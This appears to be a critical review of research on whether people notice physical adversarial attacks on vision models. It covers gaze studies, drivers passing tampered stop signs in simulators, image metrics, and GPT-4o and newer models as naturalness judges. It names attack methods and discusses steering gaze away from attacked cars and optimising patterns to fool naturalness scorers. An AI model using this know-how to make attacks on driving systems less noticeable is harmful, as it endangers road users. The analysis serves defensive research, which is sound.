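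| Edit | Chance that the real photograph's map is more spread out |
|---|---|
| Object replaced | 54% |
| Half of the picture redrawn | 58% |
| Object replaced by written instruction | 59% |

You can therefore tell very little from one person's gaze about whether a picture has been edited. But the order of the effects makes sense, because the gaze effect was smallest for simple object replacements, which participants found the most realistic. They found the images made by written instruction the easiest to recognise as fake.

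Cartella and colleagues suggest that people look longer at unfamiliar details to understand them, and otherwise move on quickly. The same explanation would fit PAN, although the attacks in PAN usually cover much of the car, while a replaced bed is only part of a room.

*Analysis of Human Perception in Distinguishing Real and AI-Generated Faces* (Huang, Gopalakrishnan and colleagues, 2024) found the opposite pattern for faces. Twenty people judged whether photographs of faces were real or AI-generated, and were right 76.8% of the time. They made more fixations, spread over a larger area, on faces they judged fake than on faces they judged real. But they also looked more, and more widely, at faces that were actually real than at AI-generated ones. Real faces that people wrongly called fake got the most attention.

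Viewing time may explain why this result differs from that of Cartella and colleagues. Participants in the face study answered at their own pace, so people who were unsure could keep looking and cover more of the picture. In PAN and in Cartella and colleagues' experiment, everyone had the same time for each image, so people who spent longer on one detail had less time for the rest.

In *You Can't Spot a Deepfake?* (2026), fixation times were also more closely related to whether people judged a video fake than to whether it was fake. Fixation times did not differ significantly between real and fake videos overall, but people looked longer at videos they called fake than at videos they called real, among both fake videos (p = .003) and real ones (p = .007). This suggests that gaze may be better evidence of what people believe about a picture than of whether anyone has altered it, which is an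 advantage for a study of naturalness.

In a larger study, *Evaluating Visual Realism of AI-Generated Videos with Eye Tracking*, Shi, Jiang and colleagues (2026) showed 40 people real and generated videos, each twice in a row. On the second viewing, people's eye jumps were 17% shorter on average for the generated videos than for the real ones. Another 50 people rated how realistic videos from five other generators looked. People who looked at much the same places in both viewings tended to rate the video as less realistic, but the rank correlations were only about 0.1 to 0.2.

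The same study also shows why it matters to compare similar scenes. Shi and colleagues found that jump lengths differed significantly between real and generated versions of the same scene. But jump lengths and other simple eye-movement measures were useless for predicting which of 300 generated videos would look realistic, because they depended mostly on what was in each scene. An analysis of PAN that mixes near and far cars could have a similar problem.

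### Would steering people's gaze make an attack look natural?

Li and colleagues propose that attackers could make patterns look more natural by designing them to spread people's gaze or draw it away from the vehicle. This assumes that where people look affects how natural a pattern seems, but the reverse is at least as plausible, since people may stare at a pattern because it looks odd. In that case, drawing their gaze away would not make the pattern look more natural. For example, a flashing billboard behind the car would reduce the share of gaze on the vehicle, but anyone who then looked at the car would find its pattern just as strange.

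The proposal could still make the attack less noticeable, because people who look at a pattern for less time may miss its flaws. People who are asked to examine the pattern, though, might not rate it as any more natural.

Li and colleagues cite *Guiding human gaze with convolutional neural networks* (Gatys, Kümmerer and colleagues, 2017) as evidence that such steering is possible. Gatys and colleagues used a model that predicts where people will look. They trained a second network to alter photographs until the predicted gaze matched a chosen target, and penalized it for distorting the picture.

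They then recorded the gaze of 23 people, who looked freely at 24 photographs and two altered versions of each for three seconds at a time. The alterations could make an object more or less likely to attract gaze, or make gaze more or less spread out over the whole image:

| Aim | Change in people's gaze | Change predicted by the model |
|---|---|---|
| More gaze on an object | +43% | +142% |
| Less gaze on an object | −22% | −74% |
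| More spread-out gaze (entropy) | +1% | +5% |
| More concentrated gaze (entropy) | −3% | −8% |

An attacker following Li and colleagues' proposal would need people to look less at the car or spread their gaze more widely, and both effects were weaker than the increase in gaze on a chosen object. The 22% reduction may also be an overestimate, because every participant saw each photograph in all three versions. When Gatys and colleagues counted only the first version each person saw, the reduction was 9%. The entropy results come from only three photographs.

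Attempts to steer gaze failed in some cases where people had a strong reason to look at something. In one photograph, the alteration was meant to draw gaze away from a man, but people looked at him 19% more. PAN's participants also had a strong reason to look at the car, since they were about to rate the picture.

Mateescu and Bajić (2022), in *Adversarial Attacks on Human Vision*, review several ways of redirecting attention. They distinguish a fast, involuntary response to things that stand out from a slower one that people can control. A dull pattern might not trigger the involuntary response, but it would not stop an inspector from deliberately looking at the car. Most of the methods they review attract attention, and only one was designed mainly to reduce it, by softening distracting textures.

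They also point out that it is easy to change what stands out in a picture but hard to keep the picture attractive while doing it. Blurring an object, for example, can make it less noticeable but may also make it look wrong. *Look here! A parametric learning based approach to redirect visual attention* (2020) found a similar trade-off when it compared a trained model with people who edited photographs by hand. Viewers found the people's edits more realistic, but the model scored higher for shifting attention.

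Later work has had more success in making objects less distracting. *Deep Saliency Prior for Reducing Visual Distraction* (2021) recoloured or camouflaged objects in photographs, among other edits, and confirmed with gaze recordings that the edits worked. But an attacker who paints a car can change only its surface, not the whole scene as a photo editor can. The most obvious way to make that surface attract less attention is to match it to the surroundings, which may hide the car without making it look natural.

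Li and colleagues left their proposal for future work, and none of these gaze-steering studies tested it. A test would need two versions of an attack that fool the model equally well, with only one designed to steer gaze. One group would look at the cars freely while an eye tracker recorded their gaze, and another would rate how natural the cars looked.

Recording real gaze would be essential, because a model that predicts gaze can be fooled. When Gatys and colleagues adjusted the pixels of a photograph directly, the model predicted the gaze pattern they wanted, but people could not tell the altered photograph from the original. An attacker who relied on the model could therefore produce a car that people still stare at, even though the model predicts they won't notice it.

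## Do people notice these attacks while driving?

Drivers could miss a sign that would look odd to them on a screen. A person rating a still image knows there is something to judge and has nothing else to do. PAN's participants looked at each car for 2.5 seconds, in which time a driver at 30 mph (48 km/h) travels about 34 metres. The driver also has to follow the road and watch for traffic, and usually has no reason to suspect tampering.

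The driver's responsibility varies with the level of automation. Garcia, Chen and colleagues (2025) explain in *Human Perception of AI Capabilities at Classifying Perturbed Roadway Signs* that drivers at Level 2 must watch the road and the car continuously, while drivers at Level 3 may stop paying attention until the car alerts them to take over. But a model can misread an altered image with high confidence, as in the panda example. Nothing would then trigger an alert, and the driver would have to notice the problem without one. UC Irvine (2025) announced that its researchers had tested attacks on the sign recognition of top-selling car brands. Low-cost attacks could hide real signs from some vehicles and make other vehicles detect signs that did not exist.

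### Pictures and videos of the same attacks

In *Human Drivers' Situation Awareness of Autonomous Driving Under Physical-world Attacks*, Zhang, Chen and Xiong (2023) showed 100 American car owners still images and a video. The attacks were a computed pattern on a stop sign and a dirt-like patch on the road that made the car misjudge its lane.

People rated from 1 to 7 how strongly they agreed that a still image showed a stop sign, or showed the lane lines clearly. They rated the altered images lower than the clean ones (p < .001), so the alterations made a visible difference.

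Each person then watched one 11-second video of a simulated drive. Of the 57 people who saw the stop-sign attack, only three mentioned anything wrong with the sign. The car had overshot the sign, but 54 people wrote that it had stopped there. A later question mentioned a stop-sign violation, but 25 of the 57 seemed not to understand why a driver would need to step in.

The other 43 people saw the car swerve off course and hit a truck. Twenty-eight of them blamed a fault in the AI, and 24 mentioned the state of the road. Several noticed the patch but took it for ice. On average, people did not believe that an intentional attack caused either situation.

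The stop-sign result may overstate how much people missed. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the sign's size, angle and distance in the video could have hidden the pattern. They also asked an open question about what had happened, so someone who saw strange marks but thought them unimportant might not have mentioned them.

People may also see the marks clearly and still trust the car. Garcia, Mishler and colleagues (2022), in *Drivers’ Understanding of Artificial Intelligence in Automated Driving Systems*, showed 205 students a stop sign with a multicoloured pattern over it. On a five-point scale, their agreement that it was a stop sign averaged 4.92, compared with 4.96 for a clean sign. Their agreement that an AI would recognise it still averaged 4.15, even though the pattern came from an attack that had reduced a model's accuracy to 0%.

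In the 2025 study, Garcia and colleagues extended the test to 11 kinds of road sign and 166 licensed drivers. They used a visible attack and noise that was hard to see. People expected AI to read signs with either attack about as well as clean ones, with ratings around 6 out of 7. A driver who believes this could notice a tampered sign and see no reason to take over.

### A virtual drive past three stop signs

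Ma and colleagues built Avara to test how people in the car respond to these attacks. It consists of a virtual-reality headset with an eye tracker and costs less than $2,000. Participants sat in a simulated self-driving car and used hand controllers to take over, brake or steer. To avoid alerting them to the attacks, the researchers advertised the experiment as a study of how easy an autonomous car was to use.

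The car passed three intersections on a suburban road with no other traffic. The stop sign at the first was clean, the one at the second had harmless dirt on it, and the one at the third was adversarial. The car stopped by itself at the first two signs and drove straight past the third.

The paper gives the number of participants as 60 in some places and 89 in others. The correct number is almost certainly 89, because the counts by age and gender in the paper's table add up to 89 and its percentages fit that total. Two more people started but dropped out before the second drive. The figure of 60 may come from an earlier draft.

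Each adversarial sign used one of five attack methods:

- FGSM: faint digital noise of the kind added to the panda picture, at two strengths (0.0175 and 0.02).
- RP2: the stickers that Eykholt and colleagues designed.
- ShadowAttack: a shadow across the sign, in three versions (0.10, 0.45 and 0.70, where a lower number means a stronger change).
- SLAP: a pattern of light of the kind a projector could throw onto the sign.
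- FTE: a computed pattern on the surface of the sign.

That makes eight versions. The paper's own count is seven, which apparently leaves out FTE, although FTE appears in the results.

Avara measured awareness in three ways. The eye tracker recorded how long people's fixations lasted, the controllers recorded whether they took over, and a questionnaire asked them to rate each sign from 1 ("Normal as usual") to 5 ("Very abnormal"). All three measures were higher for the adversarial sign than for the dirty one:

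| Measure | Dirty sign | Adversarial sign |
|---|---|---|
| Average fixation duration | 0.16 | 0.37 |
| Reported abnormality | 2.28 | 3.60 |
| Takeover | 0.16 | 0.69 |

Ma and colleagues rescaled the measures for this comparison and gave no unit for fixation duration, so the direction of the differences is clearer than their size.

Among the attacks, SLAP drew the most visual attention, together with FTE. People's fixations lasted longer on these signs, and they rated them more abnormal than the others. But the attacks that people looked at longest did not lead to the most takeovers:

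| Attack | People who took over |
|---|---|
| ShadowAttack | 81% |
| FGSM | 70% |
| FTE | 58% |
| SLAP | 52% |

One possible reason is that people can see a large dark area early enough to act, while a detailed pattern only becomes clear when the car is almost at the sign. One participant noticed the shadow on a sign "from far away" and slowed down for a better look. The differences could also be partly chance, because about 11 people saw each version per drive if the researchers spread participants evenly.

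These percentages are hard to reconcile with the overall result. Only 37 of the 89 people (42%) took over on their first drive, a lower rate than for any attack in the table. If the eight versions appeared equally often, the table would imply an overall rate of at least 62%, even if nobody took over at the RP2 sign. The percentages may therefore come mainly from a second drive, when people already knew about such attacks, or from data that excluded some participants.

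Ma and colleagues excluded cases in which the three measures disagreed. One participant took over at every intersection because they generally distrusted self-driving cars, which is a good reason to exclude that case. But removing disagreements also makes the remaining measures agree better, as with the cleaned ratings in PAN. Fixation duration and reported abnormality had a correlation of 0.56, which is fairly strong but leaves about two thirds of the variation unexplained.

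The researchers also compared Avara with a video of the drive. Of 86 people, 54 would recommend Avara for driver training and 39 would recommend the video. Nearly half of the participants found the video somewhat or very unreal. Ma and colleagues do not report whether people noticed the adversarial sign more often in virtual reality, so the comparison does not show that Avara measures awareness better.

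### Did people react to the sign or to the car?

The adversarial sign always came last, and it was the only one the car ignored. People may have taken over because they saw something wrong with the sign or because they realised the car was not slowing down. The car's behaviour may also have affected the other measures. People who expected the car to stop may have stared at the sign to check it, and being driven past a stop sign may have made them remember it as stranger than it looked.

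Ma and colleagues chose this order because of a pilot test with eight people, in which the adversarial sign came second. Many participants were surprised when the car drove past it, and they became more cautious at the dirty sign that followed. Moving the adversarial sign to the end kept this surprise from affecting the result for the dirty sign, but it also meant that the adversarial sign came last for every participant.

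The data that Avara recorded could partly separate the two explanations. The car travelled at 13.4 metres per second and normally braked at 10 metres per second squared, so its braking distance was:

13.4² ÷ (2 × 10) ≈ 9 metres

If the car normally stopped right at the sign, it would not have started braking more than 9 metres before a clean sign. Anyone who took over earlier than that at the adversarial sign could not have been reacting to the car's failure to brake, though they might have been nervous about whether it would stop. People who took over closer to the sign could have done so for either reason.

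Aliebrahimi (2022), in *Evaluating Factors That Impact Situation Awareness and Takeover Responses During Cyberattacks*, found direct evidence that some people react to the car. In this study, 20 people sat at a driving simulator with a steering wheel and three large screens. Each took four drives in random order, and each drive contained a different attack. In one, the car failed to recognise a stop sign with stickers like those of Eykholt and colleagues:

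| | Stopped the car | Did not stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Noticed the change to the sign | 7 | 8 |
| Did not notice it | 3 | 2 |

Three people stopped the car without noticing the stickers, and more than half of those who noticed them let it drive on. The table covers too few people to show how closely noticing and stopping are related, but it does show that a takeover is poor evidence that someone noticed an attack. In another attack in the study, the instrument panel kept going dark, and none of the nineteen people who noticed stopped the car.

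The reported number of people who noticed the stickers may be too high. Aliebrahimi gave people four answers to choose from when asking what had been unusual, and one was "Physical change of stop sign". Someone with only a vague impression of the sign, or none at all, could have picked that answer.

Random order removes the problem of position, but in both studies the car always ignored the tampered sign. A better test would also include a clean sign that the car ignores and an adversarial sign that it stops at. If people took over just as often at the ignored clean sign, they would be reacting to the car's behavior. If they looked longer at the adversarial sign even when the car stopped normally, they would be reacting to the sign itself.

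In Avara, more than a third of people missed the car's mistake or placed it at the wrong intersection, although there was no traffic to distract them. The car drove past a stop sign at the third intersection of the first drive. Afterward, 57 of 91 people correctly reported that it had behaved strangely there, 24 named the wrong intersection, and 10 reported nothing strange.

### Dim light and higher speed

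A further pilot test for Avara shows that driving conditions affect what people notice. Eight people drove at 45 mph (72 km/h) in dimmer light, and many struggled to make out the texture of the adversarial sign. They often started braking when they saw the sign's red colour and shape from far away, then paid it little attention as they got closer. Ma and colleagues also attribute the difficulty to distant objects looking blurred and to people not expecting stop signs to have different textures.

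Drivers can identify a stop sign from its colour and shape alone, and once they have decided to brake, they learn nothing more of use by examining its surface. Most of these attacks change only the surface, so a driver can respond correctly to the sign without noticing the attack.

The researchers then brightened the scene, changed the weather and reduced the speed to 30 mph. At that speed, a person 50 metres away reaches the sign in 3.7 seconds instead of 2.5. The main experiment therefore took place in fairly good conditions for noticing an attack, and people would probably notice less at dusk or on a faster road.

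Darkness lowered the naturalness ratings in PAN, but in this pilot it seemed to make the attack harder to notice.

### Pixel measures and what drivers noticed

Ma and colleagues also compared people's reactions with four calculated measures of how much an attack changes an image. One was the L2 distance, and another was the L1 distance, which simply adds up the sizes of all the pixel changes. Average structural similarity (ASS) compares the brightness, contrast and structure of two images. Perturbation sensitivity distance (PSD) gives more weight to changes in smooth areas. These are the rank correlations:

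| | L1 | L2 | ASS | PSD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixation duration | −0.11 | 0.36 | 0.14 | 0.29 |
| Takeover | 0.43 | −0.18 | 0.13 | −0.02 |
| Reported abnormality | −0.25 | −0.39 | −0.54 | −0.36 |

People tended to rate signs with larger changes as more normal. If larger changes made an attack more noticeable, the three distances would correlate positively with all three reactions. Ma and colleagues consider L2 more relevant to human perception than the other measures, but it had a negative correlation with reported abnormality (−0.39). ASS normally gives higher scores to more similar images, so its correlation of −0.54 may be in the expected direction.

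The measure of takeovers is also unclear. The paper defines it in one place as the share of people who took over and in another as the time at which they braked, with later times counting as higher. The 0.43 could therefore mean that, at signs with larger changes, people took over more often or that they braked later.

SLAP had a PSD score of 1.0, compared with 0.12 to 0.22 for six other versions. Ma and colleagues suggest that this high score partly explains why SLAP attracted so much attention. But PSD scores would not have predicted that people would take over most often for ShadowAttack, whose three versions scored between 0.12 and 0.21.

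The researchers conclude that common measures do not adequately capture what drivers perceive. The evidence for this is weak because the correlations probably compare only seven versions of the attacks. Ten of the twelve correlations match values that are possible when ranking seven items without ties. With seven items, a rank correlation must be about 0.79 or stronger to be statistically significant, and none of these comes close. Avara therefore provides no evidence that the measures predict what drivers notice, but its test was too small to show that they don't.

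### Does it help to teach drivers about attacks?

After the first drive, Ma and colleagues showed participants examples of adversarial stop signs and explained how such attacks work and what attackers might want. Participants then took a second drive with a different adversarial sign:

| | First drive | Second drive |
|---|---|---|
| Took over at the adversarial sign | 37 of 89 (42%) | 57 of 89 (64%) |
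| Correctly reported where the car behaved strangely | 57 of 91 (63%) | 75 of 89 (84%) |

Reported abnormality also rose significantly (p = .023). The researchers attribute these changes to the teaching, but people had also learned the route. The adversarial sign was at the third intersection again, and the questionnaire between the drives had shown them signs they "may have encountered" there. They might have taken over because they remembered where the car had failed. They had also practiced more with the controllers.

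A comparison group that drove twice without the teaching would have shown how much of the improvement came from repetition. Ma and colleagues also do not report whether people took over more often at the clean and dirty signs after the teaching. This matters because a driver who distrusts every sign will catch more attacks but will also take over needlessly. Even after the teaching, 32 of the 89 people did not take over at the adversarial sign on the second drive.

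Petkac (2026) used a fairer comparison in *Behavioral, System, and Informational Cyberattacks*, randomly assigning people to a training or placebo programme before they faced three kinds of cyberattack on connected, automated cars in a simulator. The trained drivers looked more often at information relevant to the attack and controlled the car more steadily. The study covers cyberattacks more generally, so the benefit may not carry over to altered signs.

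Another approach is to give drivers information during the drive. In the survey by Zhang and colleagues, 34 of the 43 people who watched the dirty-road video wanted the car to alert them in some way. Li, Gao and colleagues tested explanations from the car in a Level 3 driving simulator (*Enhance Human Driver Situation Awareness of Adversarial Attacks in Automated Driving Systems*). Their preliminary results suggest that explanations help more with some types of attack than with others. On a real road, though, the car could provide an alert or an explanation only if some part of its system detected a problem.

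## Can an automatic measure replace human raters?

Human ratings are slow and expensive to collect. A program that predicted them would cost almost nothing per image, so researchers could check thousands of patterns that people would never rate. PAN and SCOOTER each contain thousands of rated images, which makes them much better tests of such programs than the few stop signs in the Avara driving study.

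### Image metrics

Engineers have designed many metrics for picture quality, mostly to measure the effects of blur, noise and compression. Full-reference metrics compare a picture with its clean original, while no-reference metrics use only the picture. A photo taken on a real street rarely has an exact original, but PAN has a clean car in every view.

Li and colleagues tested 13 existing methods on PAN without training them on its ratings. These are some of the rank correlations with people's scores:

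| Metric | Uses the original? | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| SSIM (brightness, contrast and structure) | yes | 0.457 |
| E-LPIPS (LPIPS with random transformations) | yes | 0.399 |
| PSNR (squared pixel differences) | yes | 0.356 |
| MANIQA (neural network) | no | 0.274 |
| LPIPS (neural network) | yes | 0.106 |
| WaDIQaM (neural network) | no | −0.070 |

Even SSIM's correlation with human ratings may be partly due to distance. A pattern on a distant car changes fewer pixels, which raises SSIM, and people also rated distant cars as more natural. SSIM and the ratings would therefore correlate somewhat even if SSIM measured nothing relevant about the pattern. On the toy-car photographs, SSIM's correlation fell to 0.359.

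LPIPS did badly, although earlier research had found it useful for digital attacks. On the toy-car photographs its correlation was negative (−0.266). Li and colleagues suggest that patterns designed to mislead neural networks also distort the features that metrics like LPIPS rely on. That can't be the whole explanation, because SSIM and PSNR were also far from accurate and they use no neural network. A more basic problem is that full-reference metrics measure how much a picture has changed. A large painted cat and a mosaic both change a car a great deal, but people don't find them equally strange.

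In SCOOTER, Fazlija and colleagues combined eight metrics by giving each attack 0 to 5 points per metric. NCF came first with 31 of 40 points, although people had found its images the least convincing. AdvPP, which people had found the most convincing, came second to last with 17. The rank correlation between the combined score and people's ranking is about −0.55.

The number of images may partly explain this result. Some of the metrics, including the Fréchet distance, compare the whole collection of altered images with the collection of originals. The Fréchet distance tends to be larger when one collection is small. NCF had fooled the model with about 2,735 photographs and AdvPP with only 241. Across the six attacks, those with more images tended to have smaller distances (a rank correlation of −0.83), so this metric may have partly measured how often each attack worked. These metrics also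 use a neural network's summary of each picture, which may be insensitive to colour, so they could fail to penalise an unnatural colour, such as red on a lizard.

Fazlija and colleagues also tested 15 full-reference metrics on individual images. TOPIQ, which uses a neural network, matched people most consistently, but its rank correlation exceeded 0.3 for only one attack:

| Attack | TOPIQ's rank correlation with people |
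|---|---|
| SemAdv | 0.459 |
| DA | 0.267 |
| ACA | 0.135 |
| NCF | 0.127 |
| AdvPP | 0.097 |
| cAdv | −0.057 |

SSIM, the best of the existing metrics on PAN, was the worst of the 15 on SemAdv (0.071). SemAdv shifts hue and saturation but keeps the brightness component, and SSIM is mostly sensitive to patterns of brightness.

Some of these correlations are low because the human scores are imprecise. For NCF, 61 people gave 3,050 ratings to 1,839 images, or fewer than two per image. Even a perfect metric could not closely match such rough averages. But AdvPP's images had about ten ratings each, so imprecise scores can't be the main reason for TOPIQ's correlation of 0.097 there.

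### How DPA predicts a rating

Li and colleagues used PAN's ratings and gaze maps to train their own model, called Dual Prior Alignment (DPA). It predicts a score in three steps:

1. An image-recognition network, ResNet50, turns the image x into a list of 1,000 numbers, f(x).
2. The model compares this list with five prototypes, z₁ to z₅, one for each rating level. A prototype is also a list of 1,000 numbers. It starts out random, and training adjusts it until it resembles the images that people give that rating.
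3. The model converts the five similarities into probabilities and averages the rating levels, weighted by those probabilities.

The similarity is the cosine of the angle between the two lists, which is 1 if they point in the same direction and −1 if they point in opposite directions. The probability of rating ℓ and the predicted score are:

p(ℓ) = exp(cos(f(x), z_ℓ)) ÷ [exp(cos(f(x), z₁)) + … + exp(cos(f(x), z₅))]

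predicted score = 1 × p(1) + 2 × p(2) + 3 × p(3) + 4 × p(4) + 5 × p(5)

The prototypes and probabilities imitate the vague criteria and the hesitation between levels that PAN's participants had described in interviews.

Training reduces three errors at once. The first is the ordinary prediction error, averaged over the images:

L_S = average of (predicted score − MOS)²

The second compares the model's probabilities with r(ℓ), the share of people who chose each level:

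L_R = Σ p(ℓ) × log(p(ℓ) ÷ r(ℓ))

An image can have a MOS of 3 because everyone gave it a 3, or because half the people gave it a 1 and the other half a 5. Unlike L_S, L_R distinguishes these two images. L_R is zero when the probabilities exactly match the share of people who chose each level. But the published formula divides by zero whenever nobody chose one of the levels, which must happen often with 10 to 15 ratings per image. Any working version needs a small correction, such as adding a tiny share to every level.

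The third error compares the gaze map S with a map A of the regions that most influenced the model's output:

L_A = Σ (A − S)², added up over all positions

Li and colleagues added this term because they found that other models based their predictions on irrelevant background details. Grad-CAM, the usual way of calculating A, would give evidence for a rating of 1 only a fifth of the weight it gives evidence for a rating of 5. They replaced those weights with the model's probabilities.

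The total that training minimises is:

L = L_S + λ × L_R + γ × L_A

They tried different combinations of weights and settled on λ = 8 and γ = 3.

### A ceiling on the predicted score

The published formula for the probabilities has a side effect that Li and colleagues do not mention. A cosine can't be larger than 1 or smaller than −1. The most confident prediction of a 5 would therefore have a cosine of 1 with the fifth prototype and −1 with the other four:

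p(5) = e¹ ÷ (e¹ + 4 × e⁻¹) = 2.718 ÷ 4.190 ≈ 0.65

The other four levels get about 0.088 each, so the predicted score is:

5 × 0.649 + (1 + 2 + 3 + 4) × 0.088 ≈ 4.12

No image can get a higher prediction than that, even if all 15 people gave it a 5. Likewise, none can get a prediction below 1.88. PAN's clean cars averaged 3.93, so many of them probably had scores above the highest possible prediction.

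Models of this kind often multiply the cosines by a scaling factor before taking the exponential. With a factor of 10, p(5) could come very close to 1. The formula doesn't include such a factor, but the released code may. One of Li and colleagues' plots is consistent with a compressed scale, since its axis for predicted scores covers only 2.4 to 3.6, compared with 1.5 to 4.0 for human scores.

The ceiling doesn't necessarily lower the rank correlation, because a compressed scale can still put images in the right order. It matters more to anyone who reads a prediction as a MOS, because people might give a 4.6 to an image with a predicted score of 3.9.

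### How well DPA works

DPA reached a rank correlation of 0.750 on PAN images held out from training. Most of its improvement over existing metrics came from the training data rather than the model's design. HyperIQA, an existing no-reference model, had a correlation of 0.164 before training on PAN and 0.725 afterwards. The test set was a tenth of PAN, or about 269 images, which gives DPA's result a margin of error of about 0.05. Its lead over the PAN-trained HyperIQA could therefore be partly due to chance.

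This was also a fairly easy test. Li and colleagues used 80% of PAN's images for training, so the training images included the same attacks as the test images, and often the same pattern from another angle. In a harder test, they trained on six of the seven conditions and predicted the scores of the seventh, then repeated this for every condition and pooled the predictions. DPA's correlation fell to 0.547, compared with 0.493 for plain ResNet50 and 0.457 for SSIM, which needs no training.

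Even the correlation of 0.547 is less impressive than it looks, because a program that could only distinguish plain cars from decorated ones might do as well. Plain cars make up a seventh of PAN, and if they all had higher ratings than the other cars, this program would reach a rank correlation of 0.61. That is an upper limit, since some plain cars surely scored lower than some decorated ones, but a correlation over all seven conditions is clearly not a good measure of how well DPA orders the attacks.

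On the toy-car photographs, DPA reached 0.428 and HyperIQA 0.395. The photographs show the same kinds of attack as PAN, so the drop from 0.750 comes from the change of setting. Neither test covers a new attack on a real street, where both the attack and the setting would be unfamiliar.

It helps to compare these figures with what a few people could achieve. Before the last round of cleaning, the reliability was about 0.22 for one of PAN's raters and 0.81 for the average of 15. The average of k new raters should then correlate with that panel's average by about:

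√(reliability of k raters × 0.81)

For one rater this is √(0.22 × 0.81) ≈ 0.42, for two it is 0.54 and for eight it is 0.75. The automatic measures can be translated in the same way:

| Measure | Rank correlation | Roughly as good as |
|---|---|---|
| DPA, attacks seen in training | 0.750 | 8 people |
| DPA, attacks left out of training | 0.547 | 2 people |
| SSIM | 0.457 | 1 person |
| DPA, toy-car photographs | 0.428 | 1 person |

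The cleaned ratings agreed better with each other, so using them would roughly halve the numbers of people. The last row also assumes that people agreed about the photographs as well as they did about the simulated cars. By this estimate, DPA could replace a small panel for attacks it was trained on, but asking three people would be better for other attacks.

Li and colleagues also trained versions of DPA without some of its parts:

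| Version | Rank correlation with ratings | Similarity to gaze maps |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 alone | 0.692 | 0.207 |
| With the gaze term | 0.712 | 0.611 |
| With the rating term | 0.715 | 0.238 |
| With both | 0.750 | 0.718 |

The gaze term made the model rely on the places where people looked, but by itself it improved the predicted ratings by only 0.02. When the researchers left out a condition, the model's similarity to people's gaze was even higher (0.763), but its rating predictions were much worse. A model can therefore use the right part of the picture and still misjudge it. People mostly look at the car, so a simple outline of the car might have worked as well as the gaze maps without the cost of eye tracking, but the published tests don't include that comparison.

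### GPT-4o as a judge

General-purpose AI models don't need training on naturalness ratings, because researchers can describe the task in words. Fazlija and colleagues gave GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, instructions based on those for their human participants. The model rated one image at a time on the same scale from −2 to +2. Testing 2,966 images this way costs about $4.90, compared with about $293 for a study with people.

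GPT-4o rated 95.8% of the real photographs as real. For four of the six attacks, it also recognised most of the altered images:

| Attack | Altered images GPT-4o called modified | GPT-4o's gap between real and altered | People's gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| NCF | 94.7% | 3.31 | 2.72 |
| cAdv | 90.2% | 3.22 | 2.59 |
| SemAdv | 89.1% | 2.71 | 1.98 |
| DA | 88.7% | 3.32 | 2.39 |
| ACA | 61.4% | 2.44 | 1.87 |
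| AdvPP | 29.5% | 1.31 | 1.11 |

GPT-4o responded to AdvPP's changes more than the 29.5% suggests, but often not strongly enough to give a negative rating. On average it rated AdvPP's images 0.50, on the "real" side of the scale, while people rated them −0.52. But it also rated real photographs much higher than people did, at 1.81 on average. The gap between its two averages was 1.31 points, slightly larger than the gap for people. Ratings from an AI judge, like those from people, therefore need a baseline of real photographs.

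The attacks rank similarly in the two columns of gaps, with a rank correlation of 0.83. This is encouraging but not conclusive, because it covers only six attacks, and it doesn't show whether GPT-4o and people were suspicious of the same individual images. Fazlija and colleagues recommend GPT-4o only as a preliminary screen. If it calls 90% of an attack's images modified, researchers can skip the human study, but if it judges most of them unmodified, they still need human raters.

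Xie and colleagues, who designed the UYE camouflage, found that the wording of the instructions made a large difference. They compared GPT-4o's average scores for seven vehicle patterns with those of 20 volunteers:

| Instructions | Correlation with people |
|---|---|
| No special instructions | 0.60 |
| Step-by-step procedure | 0.67 |
| Scored examples | 0.72 |
| Both | 0.93 |

In the procedure, GPT-4o had to find the object and describe it before scoring it. Without special instructions, GPT-4o gave TCEGA 6.8 points and ranked it second, while people gave it 2.3 and ranked it sixth. With both additions, GPT-4o's score fell to 4.5.

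Seven patterns are too few to measure such an improvement precisely. The 95% confidence interval for the first correlation runs from about −0.28 to 0.93, so it just reaches the best result. The researchers also compared all four versions on the same seven patterns, which favours whichever version happens to suit those patterns. The volunteers' questionnaire resembled the instructions for GPT-4o, so some of the agreement may come from following the same rules rather than seeing the patterns the same way.

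A later test by Xie and colleagues covered nine patterns, four of which were new. Its published averages give a correlation of 0.76 between GPT-4o and people. This is still fairly strong but lower than the first figure of 0.93, as expected if that figure was partly luck.

### Tests of newer models

GPT-4o is now an old model, so these results may underestimate what current models can do. Few researchers have compared newer models with human ratings of adversarial images, and their comparisons have been small.

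The broadest comparison included 37 AI models and 30 people but only one image. *From Clouds to Hallucinations* (Han, Li and colleagues, 2026) added computed clouds and haze to satellite images to mislead AI systems that look up background information about a picture. When shown one of the altered images and asked whether the clouds looked artificial, 19 models (51%) and 21 people (70%) answered yes. This difference could easily be due to chance (p ≈ .12), and without an image of real clouds for comparison, we can't tell how often either group would call real clouds artificial.

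The models' disagreement with each other is more informative. Grok 4.3 called the clouds artificial, while Grok 4 and Grok 4.1 Fast called them natural. Two versions of the largest Qwen3-VL model, one of which reasons at length before answering, also gave opposite answers. A researcher who consulted only one of these models could have reported either result. None of the 37 models came from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google.

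In the logo study, GPT-6.1 Sol, a much newer OpenAI model, chose the same winner among the five attacks as people did. Zhang and colleagues don't report a correlation, and two judges choosing at random would agree one time in five. The choice was also fairly easy, because only one of the five patterns looked familiar.

Other researchers use an AI judge without checking it against people. *Revealing Physical-World Semantic Vulnerabilities* (2026) had GPT-5 score the naturalness of patches in infrared images on a five-point scale. The paper treats the scores only as a rough check on appearance. It leaves to future work whether a larger group of people would agree with them and how much they depend on the choice of judge.

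A convincing test of a current model would use the images released with PAN and SCOOTER, because they come with human ratings. It would report how well the model's scores correlate with those ratings across individual images within each attack, as well as whether the model and people rank the attacks in the same order. Researchers would also need to consider whether the model's training data included the published ratings.

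### When the score becomes the target

A computer can use an automatic measure to evaluate finished attacks, or to adjust a pattern step by step until its predicted naturalness rises. The second use is a much harder test of the measure, because the measure has to be right about patterns that the computer selected for their high scores.

Suppose a measure is usually close to people's ratings but makes some mistakes (the numbers are invented):

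| Pattern | People's rating | Error | Predicted score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3.0 | +0.1 | 3.1 |
| B | 2.8 | −0.2 | 2.6 |
| C | 2.4 | +0.9 | 3.3 |
| D | 2.6 | 0.0 | 2.6 |

Choosing the pattern with the highest prediction gives C, which people like least. The measure's average error over the four patterns is only +0.2, but this method selects the pattern that the measure overrates most. A computer that tries thousands of patterns will find even larger errors. People often call this Goodhart's law: a measure tends to become less reliable once somebody uses it as a target.

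A model that predicts naturalness is itself a vision model, so a computer may find a pattern that fools both it and the car detector.

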